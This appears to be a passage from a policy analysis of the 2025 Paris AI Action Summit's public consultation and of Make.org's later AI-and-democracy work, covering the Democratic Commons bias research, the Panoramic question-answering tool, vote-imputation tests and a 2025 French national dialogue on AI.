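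The number is hard to interpret. Eight of the 15 deliverables would be 53% and nine would be 60%, so The Future Society must have rounded, given partial credit or counted a different list. It was also scoring the response to a consultation it had helped run. Any bias could go either way, because a high score would suggest that its work had been effective and a low one would strengthen its case for further action.

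More importantly, a summit can deliver something participants wanted, but not because they asked for it. The safety report is the clearest example. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* points out that the UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, with support from more than 30 countries. An interim version came out in May 2024, four months before the consultation opened, so the consultation can't have caused the report. The Paris statement doesn't mention the report either, so even the summit deserves little credit for it.

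The consultation's influence on Current AI is harder to judge. The fund started with $400 million from the French government, other governments, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* gives a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI is by far the most substantial item on the list, and it fits the experts' request for AI in the public interest. But a fund with so many backers probably took more than two months to arrange, so the consultation more likely supported the plan than started it.

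The other two items meet only part of what participants wanted. The network of work observatories is a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Citizens had asked for help for people who lose their jobs, but an observatory can at most show governments where that help is needed.

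The energy leaderboard closely resembles the one the experts proposed, but they had also wanted mandatory efficiency standards. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* reports a warning from the researcher Kate Crawford that more efficient models may lead people to use AI more. She wanted regulators to make companies account fully for their energy sources and emissions, which a ranking of models does not do.

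The four requested items that the summit delivered all provide money or information. The items it did not deliver would have restricted companies or given outsiders a formal say. A percentage that counts a new observatory the same as a limit on dangerous systems makes the summit look more responsive than it was.

The assessment also cites citizen support of 68% and 77%. Neither is among the four scores on Make.org's results page, the lowest of which is 81%. They could be the scores of lower-ranked popular ideas, since an idea needed only to score above 63%, but this is a guess. If so, they are not poll results either.

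In April, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) were more cautious, writing in *10 AI Governance Priorities* that the summit had "partly addressed" the gaps in governance. At the side event on 11 February, 61 participants had suggested what was still missing, and the researchers condensed their answers into ten priorities. They then asked 44 civil-society organisations to rank these, with ten points for first place, nine for second and so on.

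Legally binding "red lines" for dangerous or uncontrollable AI came first, averaging 7.25 points. Independent audits, with penalties for companies that break their safety commitments, came second with 6.52. Collaborations on "AI for Good" scored 3.77, sustainability and labour protections 3.57, and further high-level summits came last with 3.16.

The organisations therefore ranked what Paris had provided near the bottom of the list. This may be partly because Paris had just provided it and they were ranking what was most urgent next. The sample is also small and self-selected. Still, the ranking suggests that civil society cared most about what the summit had not delivered.

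### Whose summit was it?

Critics said the summit's whole framing favoured industry. Schoemaker's *Where Are All The People?* reports that many observers saw it as a trade fair for French AI ambitions. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes investors and companies looking for business while everyone else seemed to attend a separate, livelier summit of side events. It adds that many civil-society groups were extremely disappointed that leaders talked about accelerating AI when they should have been discussing how to control it. The consultation gives these critics some support, because its most popular idea included fear of losing control over AI.

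Others objected more to the power of large companies than to the neglect of safety. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* backs France's effort to build public-interest AI but predicts it will fail unless governments also tackle a market rigged in favour of a few firms. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* calls the summit a missed opportunity to challenge the idea that bigger AI models are better. These objections apply particularly to Current AI, since Google, one of its funders, is among the firms that dominate the market.

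The Future Society replies that no global AI summit had ever involved so many people in its preparation. This is probably true, but there had been only two earlier summits in the series to compare it with. The reply also doesn't address the critics' complaint, which was about what leaders decided. Consulting more people does not help much if leaders then do something else.

The summit's broader agenda included work streams on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Attendees who spoke to Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* worried about a push towards deregulation, but agreed that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI.

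### Did later meetings repeat the exercise?

The next summit was in Delhi in 2026. According to CEEW, an Indian research institute whose head chaired the group on climate, it relied on seven working groups from more than 100 countries and on expert engagement groups through which researchers, companies and civil society made recommendations. This resembles the expert half of the Paris consultation rather than the public vote. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) says that Paris and Delhi demonstrated growing international engagement. However, more countries can take part in a summit without giving their citizens more say in it.

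In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris statement had supported. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how the co-chairs invited written submissions and held online and in-person consultations. Again, this process mostly suits organisations with the time and knowledge to write a submission. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) later set out joint recommendations from five coalitions of such organisations for making future dialogues more inclusive.

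Tim Davies, who had helped run the civil-society session at the Paris side event, wanted something more permanent than another consultation. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, he proposes connecting local public discussions to global meetings and warns that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. The UN apparently had no such track when he proposed it.

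## What else has Make.org done on AI and democracy?

Make.org leads a publicly funded research programme on AI in public debate, sells participation tools that use AI, and ran a second French consultation on AI a few months after the summit.

### Democratic Commons

Make.org announced a research programme called Democratic Commons in April 2024 with Sciences Po, Sorbonne University and the CNRS, France's national research centre. The public investment bank Bpifrance is providing €6 million, according to Sorbonne University's *AI & Democracy*. Work began in September 2024. More than 50 researchers and engineers were to spend two years deciding which democratic principles large language models (the systems behind chatbots) should respect, and measuring and correcting the models' biases.

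In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) proposes five principles: participation, pluralism, responsibilities, deliberation, and agreement or disagreement. He divides them into 19 indicators and applies these to five jobs that AI could do on a platform: moderating, translating, summarising, helping people write and facilitating discussion. For equal consideration, for instance, a tester would check whether an AI moderator is harsher on certain ideas, or whether a summary gives some ideas more space than others. Reber, one of the programme's research directors, also criticises platforms where people write very briefly and can't interact, a description that fits Make.org's 140-character consultations.

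The programme's most detailed bias test concerns translation. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, took 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches in 2011, each available in 21 languages, and had five models translate them in all 420 directions. They scored the results with two automatic measures: sBLEU, which compares the wording with the existing translation, and COMET, a trained model that estimates quality. For each pair of languages, they ranked eight political groups from worst (0 points) to best (7), then averaged the points. A fair model would give every group about 3.5. These are the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B:

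| Political group | Points on sBLEU | Points on COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| Centre right | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Eurosceptics | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members outside any group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

All five models translated the Socialists, Liberals and centre right better than the far left and the members outside any group. Differences in topic did not fully explain the gap. But the gaps behind these rankings can be small. In one set of results, translations into English scored 41.6 on sBLEU for the Socialists and 39.8 for the far left. The researchers want human judges to confirm the findings before anyone acts on them.

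*Eighteen Months In* (2026), Make.org's progress report, says that none of the twelve models tested in a related study from the programme reliably preserved a speaker's political stance in translation. This matters for Make.org because it sells multilingual consultations.

Language models can also attribute to people statements they never made. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite citizens' contributions as clear, self-contained opinions, which human annotators then corrected. Democratic Commons funded the work, but the contributions came from the Grand Débat National, a consultation held by the French state in 2019, not from Make.org. In a sample of 100 rewrites that needed correction, 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions that the citizen had never written, although the instructions forbade such additions. A small model trained on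 the corrected examples added material in only 2% of cases, compared with 19% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, but it still misread or oversimplified 12% of contributions.

By August 2026, the Democratic Commons page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, offered this dataset, a machine-annotated version with 240,000 contributions, and a model that splits contributions into separate arguments. *A Year On* (2025), the programme's first-year report, lists bias-corrected language models among the planned results. In its launch announcement, the programme also promised every state and city in the world free access to AI that respects democratic principles. The argument-splitting model is useful to researchers but falls well short of that promise.

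### Panoramic

Panoramic is Make.org's tool for answering questions from a chosen body of documents. A search engine finds passages close in meaning to the question, usually 30 to 50, and a language model writes a short answer from them. Links take the reader to the relevant page of a report or moment in a video. Combaz, Mas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Enhance Legislative Engagement* that Make.org also varies how strictly the model must keep to the documents. The limits are tight for advice on cancer treatment and looser for summaries of a technology conference.

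The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) launched Panoramic with Make.org to publicise the work of France's citizens' convention on the end of life. The convention's members, chosen by lot, had debated assisted dying, and few people would watch 40 hours of their discussions. Make.org has since used the tool for several EU conferences and, with Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, for a guide to party programmes before the country's 2025 federal election.

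Hélène Landemore, who sat on the convention's governance committee, told Democracy Technologies that Panoramic mostly repeated what experts had said. The organisers had filmed the plenary sessions but not the citizens' small-group discussions. David Mas of Make.org accepted the point and suggested adding anonymous summaries of those discussions. Landemore still valued the tool for transparency, and she sits on the supervisory board of Democratic Commons. Her objection shows that links to sources let readers check what an answer contains, but not what the recordings or the search left out.

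There is little evidence of Panoramic's accuracy. Mas said that it sometimes misses things but doesn't invent answers to honest questions. He gave no error rate. Combaz and colleagues report that 40% of visitors clicked on something during their first visit, which shows that they were interested but not that they understood.

The closest thing to an independent evaluation is the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU civic engagement* (2026). The study grouped 94 digital tools and selected 11 cases, according to a notice of the same title from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies. Make.org says the study praised Panoramic for making debates easier to explore but warned of inconsistent answers, lost nuance and too little clarity about how it produces its answers. Make.org titled its article on the study *EU Institution recognise Panoramic as leading AI tool*,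 although the text says only that the study recognised it as "one of the emerging AI tools". The company says it had already anticipated and reduced the risks, but it reports no test results.

### AI in Make.org's own consultations

Make.org also uses AI to analyse what participants write. In 2026, well after the summit consultation, it presented its newest system, Sensemaking. The system looks for agreement, disagreement and concrete suggestions in thousands of contributions, then drafts summaries in small steps that staff can check and correct. Checking is essential if models tend to add reasons that citizens never gave, but with tens of thousands of contributions, staff can probably check only a sample against the originals.

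Make.org has become more cautious about using AI to help people write. In 2024, Combaz and colleagues suggested that AI could propose better phrasing. In the latest version of Dialogue, the company's commenting tool, the AI can only ask neutral follow-up questions and may not reword a contribution. This design is safer, and the research on rewriting may have influenced it.

### Can software fill in missing votes?

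In September 2026, Lequeu and colleagues published a test of methods for predicting how participants would have voted on proposals they didn't vote on. Polis, a rival participation platform, fills in each of these missing votes with the proposal's average vote before sorting participants into groups. The test used 14 sets of votes, including four from Make.org consultations on tax, healthcare, foreign digital interference and the future of Europe. Those four consultations had almost 90,000 participants and more than a million votes in total.

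The researchers hid some real votes, had each method predict them, and checked whether the predictions matched the individual votes and preserved the overall pattern of opinion. A method can predict most votes correctly and still distort that pattern. In the paper's illustration, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly but cuts one proposal's approval from 80% to 40%.

No method passed the main test on any dataset. Sound predictions would have put about 95% of approval rates within the margin of error of the real ones. The methods also failed to preserve groups of like-minded voters. The best averaged 22.9 on a scale where 100 means the groups stayed the same. More votes per participant made individual predictions more accurate but barely improved the predicted approval rates, so longer voting sessions would not fix the problem.

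The methods also predicted social groups' approval poorly. For each proposal, the researchers found the group whose approval a method misjudged most. Even the best method was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points for these groups. This average reflects only the worst case for each proposal and comes from just three datasets, one of them from Make.org. A few wrong predictions can also change the result a lot in a small group.

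In the summit consultation, the average participant voted on about 2% of the accepted proposals, so about 98% of the entries in a table of every participant's vote on every accepted proposal would have been predictions. Publishing the real votes with a margin of error is better.

The study suits Make.org commercially. One of its employees was a co-author, Democratic Commons paid for the work, and the results count against a practice used by rivals such as Polis. But the researchers released their code and data, so rivals can check the findings.

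### The summit evening and the Alliance

Make.org also used the Paris summit to promote its views on AI policy. On 10 February 2025 it held an official side event for more than 1,200 people (*AI & Democracy high-level evening AI Action Summit Welcoming Event*, 2025). Speakers included the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang. The consultancy KPMG France and Docaposte, part of the postal group La Poste, were partners.

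Make.org's founders said they wanted to forge a "historic pact between AI and democracy", but their account of the evening describes speeches and no agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called for more investment and simpler rules for business. Participants in the summit consultation had asked for stronger rules, though simpler rules are not necessarily weaker.

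The company continues this advocacy through the Worldwide Alliance for AI and Democracy. Make.org's sales presentation, *Digital engagement in the service of society* (2025), describes the Alliance as an independent coalition of civil society, universities, companies and public institutions.

### The 2025 national dialogue on AI

Make.org's second consultation on AI ran from 12 June to 5 October 2025. Its question was how AI could improve the lives of French people while limiting the risks, which the summit consultation's question had not mentioned. Its initiators were the consultancy Kéa, the state investor Caisse des Dépôts, the computer-science institute Inria, La Poste and the technology fair VivaTech. Its partners included the ministry for AI, the Conseil national du numérique and the French Red Cross.

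The results page, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, reports 33,922 participants, 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes. That is almost three times as many participants as in the summit consultation but fewer votes, because people cast only about three each instead of ten. Each proposal received about 100 votes on average. By the formula Lequeu and colleagues use, a proposal with 60% support from 100 votes has a 95% range of roughly 50% to 69%, so results for single proposals are less certain than in the summit consultation. The organisers had planned a two-month consultation with a target of 100,000 votes. They may have kept it open for almost four months to reach that target.

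Men cast 57% of the votes and women 41%. The age balance was better than in the summit consultation, as people aged 55 and over cast 40% of the votes and make up 42% of the population. Make.org also published votes by region this time, and each region's share of the votes was within two percentage points of its share of the population. These figures can't show whether people already worried about AI were more likely to take part.

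The most popular ideas again concerned control:

| Main idea | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Protect personal data and intellectual property | 87% |
| Strengthen the ethical, legal and democratic framework for AI | 87% |
| Keep humans in control of decisions | 85% |
| Make AI companies take responsibility | 81% |
| Regulate AI internationally | 78% |

Like the earlier scores, these aren't poll results. The focus on companies is new, since no popular idea in the summit consultation involved holding them to their promises.

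Participants still disagreed about where to use AI. A proposal to use AI for faster public services, under ethical and transparent control, won by 52% to 37%, while one to hand every possible public-service task to AI lost by 36% to 44%. Participants also split over giving every pupil personal AI support (37% for, 42% against) and banning minors from using language models (45% for, 38% against). Although they wanted human control of AI, they rejected limiting it to licensed users such as researchers and doctors, by 29% to 56%.

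Make.org had promised to turn the results into strategic guides on jobs, education and public services, with practical solutions and policy recommendations, according to *Lancement du Dialogue national sur l’intelligence artificielle à Viva Technology* (2025). Partners and citizens were to develop the guides in workshops after Make.org analysed the votes. The results page offers the analysis for download but does not mention the guides, so it is unclear whether they were published.

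### Can Make.org sell AI tools and advise on their risks?

Make.org has a commercial interest in how people judge AI in democratic participation, a subject it receives public money to study. Its sales presentation offers clients its expertise on AI and democracy alongside its products. The company has also influenced what the researchers study. Reber credits Make.org staff with helping to devise the programme's 13 democratic uses of AI. Panoramic already does one of these, summarising party programmes for voters.

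Make.org replies that building these tools puts it in a good position to understand their risks. It also points to open-source releases, human checks and a supervisory board of outside experts. Combaz and colleagues accept that Make.org must show that an AI facilitator is neutral before using it to lead citizens' debates.

The research gives this reply some support. University researchers did much of the work, and their main findings are warnings about translation, rewriting and predicted votes. If the company had controlled the results, it would probably have chosen more flattering ones. Researchers at Sciences Po are also studying how the design of participation platforms, including Make.org's, favours certain forms of expression.

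But the studies of translation, rewriting and vote prediction do not measure how often Panoramic and Sensemaking, the systems Make.org's clients rely on, make mistakes. Outside researchers could put a few hundred questions to Panoramic and compare its answers with the original documents. A public body considering the tool would learn more from this inexpensive test than from any statement of principles.
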